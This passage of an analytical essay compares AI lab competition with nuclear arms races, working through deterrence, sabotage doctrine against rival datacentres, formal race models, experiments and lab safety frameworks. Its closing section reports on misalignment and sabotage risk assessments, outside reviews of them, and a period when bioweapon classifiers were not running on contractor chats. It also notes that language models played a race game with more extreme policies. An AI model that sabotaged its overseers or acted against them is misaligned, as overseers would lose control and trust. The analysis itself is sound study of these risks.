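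The timing of the cuts also counts against the idea that certain retaliation ended the build-up. The American stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, from 22,217 warheads to 10,979, though retaliation was no more certain than it had been in 1967. But the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the two governments had much less to fight about. Now rivalry is growing again, and the number of warheads available for use worldwide rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

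States that only wanted to be able to retaliate needed a fairly stable number of weapons, although new technology could raise it. The number was never stable for the superpowers, because they also wanted to destroy each other's weapons, protect distant allies and avoid looking weaker. For those purposes, every weapon one side added gave the other a reason to want more.

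## Whether a lab can have anything like a secure deterrent

The superpowers were able to build enough weapons for a secure deterrent, though they went on to build far more. A lab that fears its rivals may have no comparable point at which it has enough. It can make its models safe enough, at least the ones it has now, but that addresses its fear of unsafe models rather than its fear of rivals. The table compares a state's position with a lab's position under each of these fears.

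| | State that fears a first strike | Lab that fears a rival's lead | Lab that fears harm from its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | A hostile state | Other labs, and states that back them | Its own models and people who misuse them |
| Possible loss | Its weapons, then its cities | Customers, researchers and influence | Public trust, while outsiders may lose their lives |
| Speed | Within an hour | Over months or years | Anything from hours to years |
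| Protection | Weapons that survive the attack | Better models, money and computing power | Tests, safeguards and delay |
| Is there a ceiling? | Yes, if the state only wants to retaliate | No, because rivals keep improving | Yes for one model, but a stronger model needs more |
| Can rivals tell protection from a threat? | Sometimes, as with missile submarines | Rarely, since a model that keeps customers also takes them | Usually, since a filter against weapons questions harms no competitor |

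### Why a safety margin is not a second strike

A second-strike force protects a state from the threat that made it want weapons, because a rival has nothing to gain by attacking. A lab's safety margin does not remove a rival lab's incentive to compete. If Anthropic halved the chance that its models would help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI would still gain by releasing a better model, and Anthropic would still lose customers to it. The margin also reduces only the risk from Anthropic's own models, so an epidemic that began with a careless competitor's model would still harm everyone.

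Safety affects competition when a lab decides whether to release a model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a leading ranking in October 2026, but Google offered it first to a small number of cybersecurity defenders and gave no date for wider release, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026). Better safeguards might have let Google sell it widely at once. So a wider safety margin can help a lab compete, but only if its model is already good enough. A wider margin also makes the next model more profitable, and some formal models of races predict that safety improvements can speed them up.

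Two states can both have secure deterrents and feel safe at the same time. Two labs can likewise both have wide safety margins, but they can't both be ahead. Among labs that feel secure only when they lead, at most one can feel secure at a time.

### When being outpaced would be like being disarmed

A lab that loses its lead still has its models, computers and most of its staff, so it can try again, while a state that loses its weapons in a first strike may never be able to. The comparison works only if the leading lab can turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

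The most likely way to do this is to have AI carry out AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the leader's advantage might then last for years or indefinitely.

Faster research doesn't necessarily make a lead permanent, though. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another, and each becomes ten times faster once it reaches a certain level. By the time the second lab reaches that level, the first has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The second lab then speeds up too and makes the same progress in three months. The gap between their models is ten times as wide, but the second lab is still three months behind. If research only doubled in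 speed, as Anthropic now expects, the same lead would amount to six months of progress at the old pace.

The leader would therefore have to use those three months to stop the follower, such as by buying up the supply of chips or winning so many customers that the follower ran out of money. A government with the better AI might try to disable the other side's computers. If nothing like this can be done in that time, the follower is hurt by falling behind but can still catch up.

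People may still act on the belief that it is irreversible. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the prize for reaching AGI first is so large that deterrence fails, because each side would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test.

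### How long leads have lasted

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

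These figures somewhat understate how long a lab can stay ahead. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months.

The lead in the testing firm Artificial Analysis' ranking also changed hands often in 2026. At the start of the year, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within two points of each other, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Anthropic then took first place, but *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported that Google soon overtook it by four points. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took a four-point lead. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) found that the lead had shrunk to one point in under six weeks, while the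 number of labs scoring above 50 had risen from two to six.

Anthropic pulled ahead again on 1 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored its new model five points above any other company's. Later that month, on a revised version of its index, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's model. OpenAI's previous best model was six points behind on the same version, so a single release closed the gap.

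Google's year is the best evidence that a lab can recover. After taking first place in February, it went more than seven months without a new flagship model. By September its best model scored 41, while the leaders scored 53. Its new Gemini 4 Argon then matched the leaders' 53 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later Google was first again, by only one point (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks after that, it released a slightly better model and came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google could afford to fall behind, though, because it had other income.

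Even models that anyone can download are less than a year behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The gap may be larger than public tests suggest, since developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* estimates eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six on public ones.

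So far, then, losing the lead has been much less like losing a nuclear arsenal than the labs' fears imply. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a lab might be further ahead with a model it keeps to itself. They also describe a period in which followers could do research about as fast as leaders. If the leading lab's AI starts doing most of the lab's research, the past few years will be a poor guide to how quickly others can catch up.

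### What might count as enough for a lab

A large lead is the most obvious candidate for a secure deterrent, but a lab uses it up by waiting, as Anthropic would if it delayed as promised. To stay six months ahead, a lab has to improve as fast as its rivals for as long as they keep improving.

A more modest option is a profitable niche. The lab could stop trying to build the best model and serve customers who mainly want something cheap, reliable or suited to their industry. But general-purpose models keep getting better and cheaper in every niche. Over eight days in July 2026, the price of performance just below the frontier fell by a half to two-thirds. Google had long been weak at coding, but by November its Gemini 4 Neon matched Anthropic's best models on Artificial Analysis' coding index at about half the cost per task. A niche is safer if customers have another reason to stay, such as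 long contracts or software that would be hard to replace. Such a niche might keep the lab in business, but it would not protect the lab from a rival with a decisive advantage.

A lab's closest equivalent to a second-strike capability may be the ability to catch up quickly. A lab that can match any new model within a few months doesn't need to be first, just as a state with hidden submarines doesn't need more missiles than its enemy. Several labs can have this ability at once, and it makes a rival's lead less valuable because the rival has only a few months to benefit from it. Google showed this ability in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI showed it in July, when its Kimi K3 entered the ranking in third place.

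But a fast follower still has to buy computers and train large models, so it scales nearly as much as the leader. It can more easily wait a few weeks at a dangerous moment than stop altogether. Following also becomes harder if the leader keeps its best models private, or if a lead of a few months becomes enough to win. The ability to catch up quickly would slow the whole field only if most labs were content to follow, because there would then be no leader to keep up with.

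A government could also protect a lab by helping guard its models against foreign spies, or by promising to buy its services or rescue it from bankruptcy. These measures would protect the lab from theft and from running out of money, but not from a domestic competitor with a better model. The US government can't protect Anthropic and OpenAI from each other without limiting how they compete. It might also want something in return for its help, and a government that feared China would probably want the labs to scale faster.

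### Deterrence by sabotage

States may have a way of feeling secure that labs lack. Hendrycks and colleagues call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They have reason to, because an overwhelmingly powerful AI would put them at the state's mercy if the state could control it, and would endanger everyone if it couldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

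The sabotage could begin with spying. Agents or hackers might then secretly tamper with training to make the finished model mediocre, much as the Stuxnet computer worm quietly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a datacentre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the datacentre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Defending against all this would be very hard. No state can currently protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to attempt such defences, on the model of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. They also want datacentres built far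 from cities, and inspections to show which ones are only running AI for ordinary customers.

If MAIM worked, it would give a state something like sufficiency. China, for example, would only need to be able to sabotage an American bid for dominance, not match American AI. Unlike a lab's safety margin, this ability would directly address the fear of a rival's lead.

However, a state with a second-strike force can wait until after an attack to respond, whereas MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the sabotage is rather like a first strike. If the United States expected an attack on its datacentres, it might hide its most advanced work or hurry to finish it. China would then have more reason to attack early. This is close to the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

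It would also be hard to know when to act. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is difficult to count, and measurements of its abilities are often wrong. A datacentre automating AI research may look much like one answering customers' questions. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

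A government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug also won't be deterred from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless see an advantage in training runs often going wrong by themselves, because this gives saboteurs cover. They do want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, but a general warning deters less than an attack that the victim recognises.

The threat may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless. Leaders might take the risk if they saw clear signs that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. By then, though, sabotage might no longer work.

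### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

MAIM assumes that a large enough lead in AI would threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed state. The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even if the invader has a much better army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If AI made America or China many times richer, neither could use the money to conquer the other.

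To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under realistic conditions. If 1,000 of them each had an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all 1,000 working would be only 37 per cent. The defender could make the strike harder still by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or moving missile submarines out of the enemy's reach into a lake such as Superior or Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be a complete defence, because a state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities.

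Fearon also doubts that clever ideas would quickly become weapons. A superhuman AI might design a superb drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories and train the army to use it. A few months' lead in AI might be over before any of this happened.

Rendall and colleagues reply that our guesses about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas' guesses about how humans could defeat them. This is a reasonable warning against certainty, but the same reasoning could support almost any fear about AI. Fearon's argument is more convincing for AI that is only somewhat better than people, because it relies on practical obstacles that such an AI would also face.

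Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might still attack first. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken nuclear forces as they are now deployed, and that states might start another arms race to restore them. He also accepts that AI could matter in wars over less vital territory. For example, China could use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

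If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already give the United States and China something close to "enough" against each other. The weapons would protect either country from conquest even if it fell behind in AI, so the case for a national race would be much weaker and both countries would have less need for MAIM. But nuclear weapons don't protect against losing control of AI, a danger on which Fearon takes no position, and they can't stop a terrorist from using AI to make a pathogen.

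### Why a company cannot do the same

A private lab has nothing comparable to either deterrent. American nuclear submarines may protect the United States from China, but they don't protect Anthropic from a domestic competitor such as OpenAI. A lab also can't lawfully break into a competitor's datacentre, and threatening to do so would put it at greater risk from the police than from the competitor. Anthropic would have particular trouble threatening Google because it relies on Google's computers.

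A threat of retaliation wouldn't suit the situation anyway, because a rival that releases a better model hasn't attacked anyone. The lab's lawful responses are mostly ways to compete harder, such as cutting its prices, hiring the rival's researchers or releasing a better model of its own. These may hurt the rival, but none of them makes it pointless for the rival to keep improving its models.

Under MAIM, labs would be the targets of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state could spy on most AI companies with a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone. A foreign government would have the most reason to sabotage whichever lab was closest to a decisive advantage. A lead that protected a lab from its competitors could therefore make states more likely to attack it.

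Labs do have one protection that states lack. The parties in Herz's security dilemma have no authority above them, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to the American government. It could restrain each lab to protect the other, which nobody can do for the United States and China.

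## What models of races predict when safety improves

A lab can't make itself secure against its rivals the way a nuclear state can, but it can make its own AI safer. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races that suggest how labs would respond. In several of them, labs give up part of the added safety to go faster, and in a few cases they speed up so much that the danger grows.

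### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A lab can expand, by training a much larger system, or hold. Expanding lowers its payoff by *c* = 15 and carries a probability *p* of an accident that would lower it by a further *D* = 200. The lab loses *L* = 40 in customers and influence if it holds while its rival expands, and gains *G* if it expands while its rival holds.

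When the rival expands, the net benefit of expanding is *L* − *pD* − *c*, because the lab avoids the loss but pays the cost and runs the risk. When the rival holds, the net benefit is *G* − *pD* − *c*. Suppose safety research cuts the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

| Net benefit of expanding | *p* = 10% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival expands | 5 | 23 |
| Rival holds, *G* = 10 | −25 | −7 |
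| Rival holds, *G* = 30 | −5 | 13 |

At 10 per cent, the lab expands only if its rival does, so this is an assurance game. At 1 per cent, a lab that could gain 30 expands whatever its rival does. If both labs could gain 30, both expand and each gets −17, whereas each would have got 0 if both had held. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, so reassuring each lab that the other will hold no longer helps.

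A lab that could gain only 10 still holds if its rival holds. It would do so even if accidents were impossible, because the gain is smaller than the cost of expanding. Greater safety therefore can't turn this security-seeking lab into a gain-seeking one, but it does strengthen the lab's incentive to match a rival that expands. The fine needed to stop it from matching rises from just over 5 to just over 23.

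A secure nuclear deterrent instead reduces *L*, the loss from holding while the rival builds. If *L* fell to zero while *p* stayed at 10 per cent, expanding would be a bad choice in every row of the table. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, give a reason to doubt that *L* would ever fall to zero for AI. Extra warheads add little once a state has enough, but each advance in AI brings new income and abilities, and some might bring a sudden jump in power.

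A safer technology can also lead to more accidents. The chance of at least one accident falls from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent if both labs were already expanding, but rises from zero to about 2 per cent if both had been holding.

The example is heavily simplified. It assumes that the labs choose once, at the same time, and know each other's payoffs. The safety improvement is free, reaches both labs and does not affect *L* or *G*. The example also assumes that a lab bears all the harm from an accident, although most of the harm from a real catastrophe would fall on other people. A lab that bore only a tenth of the harm would behave at a 10 per cent risk of an accident as the lab in the table does at 1 per cent. Better safety would change its behaviour very little, because the risk hardly deterred it to begin with.

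Regulation can reverse this result. Suppose a regulator limits how risky a lab's systems may be, tightens the limit as safeguards improve, and halts any lab that exceeds it. Expanding always has a 50% chance of exceeding the limit, and a halted lab loses the income from its existing systems. A lab with dangerous systems can sell them to few customers and has only 10 to lose, while a lab with safe systems can sell them widely and has 80 to lose. The expected loss from a halt therefore rises from 5 before the improvement to 40 after it. With *G* = 30, the net benefit of expanding now falls from −10 to −27 if the rival holds, and from 0 to −17 if the rival expands. The safer lab holds in both cases because it has more income to lose. If the regulator never tightened the limit, safer systems would be less likely to exceed it, and expanding could become worthwhile again.

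### Fatigue and grievance

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described how an arms race develops over time. In *Arms and Insecurity*, which came out in 1960, after his death, a country with *x* arms facing a rival with *y* arms changes its stock at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival. The "fatigue" term, *a*, is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The "grievance" term, *g*, makes it arm even against a rival with no weapons. If the rival follows the same equation and fatigue is stronger than reaction, each country's arms settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*). If reaction is stronger, both countries' arms grow without limit.

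For labs, *x* could stand for spending on scaling. Fatigue would include the cost of computing and the trouble that unsafe systems cause, such as accidents and delayed releases. The hope of profit or cures would take the place of grievance, since it would keep a lab scaling even with no rival. Suppose *k* = 1, *a* = 2 and *g* = 10. Both labs settle at 10. If better safety lowers fatigue, *a*, to 1.5, they settle at 20. If one of them then quits for good, the other drops to about 6.7 but doesn't stop.

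Without any grievance, both labs wind down to zero as long as fatigue, the restraint from their own costs, is stronger than their reaction to each other. Fear alone can sustain a race only if reaction is stronger, and safety improvements could make it so by lowering those costs. But Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they didn't stop to think, whereas later theorists assume that competitors do think and choose their best reply to one another.

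### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

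A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team with high enmity may fear the rival's victory or just want the prize for itself, and *e* doesn't distinguish between the two.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, which matters more when enmity is high. It is also more likely to ruin a victory it would have had anyway, which matters less when there are many teams, because each team then seldom wins. The two effects balance when safety equals *μ*/(*en*). If that value is above 1, safety is 1.

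Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

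Knowledge about capabilities makes a race more dangerous because a team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams always improves safety. Adding teams usually reduces it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, the winner of a race with many teams is probably a strong team, which has little need to take risks.

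In these formulas, halving the score a team gives up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling *μ*. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information, doubling *μ* from 1 to 2 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero. A higher *μ* lowers the risk in all three information conditions, so reducing the score lost to safety never makes disaster more likely. But this follows from the model's assumptions that teams can't use the improvement to build a more powerful AI and can't decide whether to enter the race, which is the choice Grace thinks people overlook.

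Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply this model to states and add luck, so the better performer doesn't always win. The more "decisive" a race is, the more a small lead improves a state's chances. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain little from cutting corners on safety when the outcome is mostly luck.

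The early work on the atomic bomb seems to fit. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. They spent far more on it, became secretive, and eventually went ahead with the first test despite some physicists' lingering fear of igniting the atmosphere. But the United States had entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

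Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than secrecy in very decisive races, where a small lead matters a lot, and safer in the rest. In less decisive races, two states that know they are close have less reason to cut corners, and a state that knows it is far behind may give up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which brings the model closer to the labs' situation. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it provides less safety. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information, each state provides 45 per cent less safety than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless safety is already at its maximum.

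### When extra speed cancels the benefit

Labs can use better safety to attempt something more ambitious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this choice for two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any time, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits, but if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

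Suppose safety research reduces the risk from 21 per cent to 16 per cent. Each deployment of the most powerful version is safer, but the states go from never using it to always using it, so a disaster becomes more likely overall. A further reduction from 16 per cent to 5 per cent would be a pure benefit because the states already always use that version. Stafford and colleagues call the change in behaviour "risk compensation", as with drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

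Safety research is more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they deploy dangerous technology even when the risk is high. Moderate rivals hold back because of the danger, so safety research is more likely to backfire between them. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both as worried about catastrophe as they say, they are closer to moderate rivals. These results assume that the states settle on the least risky pattern of behaviour available to them, which real rivals might not do.

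Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an online tool for exploring a related model, is more reassuring. It considers a safety advance highly unlikely to increase risk in practice, because the advance would have to work at every level of performance and the result also depends on a particular rule for deciding who wins. However, it finds that competition can completely erode the benefit of a small advance. Larger advances help once more performance becomes too expensive to be worth pursuing, because companies then can't turn extra safety into more performance. Scaling raises the level of performance at which this happens, so labs with growing supplies of computing power may keep using the extra safety to pursue more performance.

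*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing only safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably improve safety when they are just a little more careful than their competitors.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the offset. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Faster labs are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

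Before safety research improves, each lab in Gan's model spends 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. But the labs raise the share spent on capability research to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the shift toward capability research cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain in safety.

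Gan also ran the model with every lab using 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent. The labs put all the rest into capability research, including computing power that had served customers, and the chance of catastrophe was still 54 per cent. If the three labs instead followed a common rule on speed that maximised their joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would be about 6 per cent. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to slow the race. The companies promised safety controls and audits but accepted no limit on speed.

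Even labs that follow the common rule speed up a little when safety research becomes more productive, so some offsetting is sensible, just as a safer road may justify a slightly higher speed limit. The racing labs go much too fast because each wants to take the prize from the others and ignores the losses that its own catastrophe would cause them. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12 per cent. If the labs still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger they added, it would fall to 33 per cent.

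These labs use up part of any safety improvement because they compete for gain, even though none fears that a rival will destroy it or put it out of business. But Gan's figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend 50 per cent. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

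### Smaller dangers and cheaper pauses

Labs could also use better safety to continue development for longer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but might cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profits from scaling, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The illustrative lab with *G* = 30 changed its behaviour in the same way.

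A firm with no active rival stops development when the risk of going slightly further outweighs the proportional increase in its profits. Suppose that another month of development always adds about 10 per cent to profits, and that the monthly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each month. The firm stops after 10 months, having run a total risk of about 39 per cent. If better safety makes the monthly risk rise half as fast, the firm continues for 20 months and runs a total risk of about 63 per cent. With these numbers, the technology is safer at every stage, but a disaster is more likely because the firm continues for longer. An AI lab without competitors could make the same choice.

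*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Society can safely handle a certain level of capability, which rises steadily as safety research advances. A disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above that level. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing no faster than the safe level rises.

Which of these is stable depends on how dangerous it is to be above the safe level. Write *α* for the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* for the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *v* for the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If the danger is below (1 − *v*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *v*)*α*, racing is no longer stable but pacing is. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.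 With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a constant danger of 0.3 for any firm above the safe level, the results are:

| Speed of safety research | Firms race if danger is below | Racing is unstable if danger is above | Stable at a danger of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of top speed | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 80% of top speed | 0.2 | 0.4 | Either |
| 90% of top speed | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

Safety can therefore improve in two ways that have opposite effects on racing. If going beyond the safe level becomes less dangerous, perhaps because emergency measures would contain most of the damage, firms have less reason to hold back. Faster safety research gives them more reason to hold back, because they can advance faster while staying safe. A firm that can safely advance at 90 per cent of its top speed gains little by racing, yet still takes on the full danger of going beyond the safe level.

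Amodei's case for pacing relies on the second kind of improvement. Unlike the firms in this model, real labs can speed up that research, although doing so may take researchers and computing power away from making their AI more capable.

### People playing the race

Experiments can partly test whether people behave as these theories assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and analysed the decisions of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

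Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a player who chose unsafe development in half the rounds would face a 30 per cent risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. This is mildly good news about offsetting, because people who take the same chances when a technology becomes safer keep the whole benefit. But the players risked only their own winnings, and 60 per cent is still a very high risk, so the result is weak evidence of how a lab would behave after reducing an already small risk of catastrophe.

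The opponent's previous move mattered more. After an unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high, while a player's general appetite for risk had no significant effect. This seems to fit the fear account better than simple greed, though a player who only wanted to win might also copy a faster opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier language models on the same game and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

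Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind made players more reckless, and named their paper after this finding. The evidence for it is weaker, because they looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. The basic effect of a player's position was also barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

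## What labs did when they judged their safeguards adequate

Several formal models of races predict that labs will use better safety to go faster. Since May 2025, labs have repeatedly declared their safeguards adequate and then trained stronger models, which looks like the same behaviour. But the comparison holds only if the labs had a safety margin or believed they did. A lab both estimates the risk from its own models and decides how much risk to accept, so it can easily overrate its own safeguards.

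### What the labs claimed and who checked

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against people seeking help making chemical or biological weapons. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that read conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, though it had not established that it was. In July, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High ability in biology. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff report on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the report, and the company's leaders decide.

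Anthropic has published more about misalignment, the danger that a model will act against the intentions of the people in charge of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models in use that summer posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic still called the risk very low in February 2026 but raised its rating to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These ratings leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic says the risk "remains" low in one version of the system card (a safety document that accompanies a release) for its Mythos 5 model, and remains very low in another.

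Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust didn't ask for one for the August report.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, has nevertheless reviewed several of these assessments. In February, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based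 on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

METR's reviewers had much more access for some sections of Anthropic's August report than for others. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. The team that reviewed the section on automated research also saw extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

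METR's agreement supports the claim that Anthropic had some margin in these areas. But for eleven months Anthropic believed that one of its safeguards was fully on when it was not. From May 2025 until April 2026, its classifiers against biological weapons did not run on chats with contractors, and 133 million chats went through without them. The added danger may have been small, since contractors are presumably less likely than the public to be looking for a weapon.

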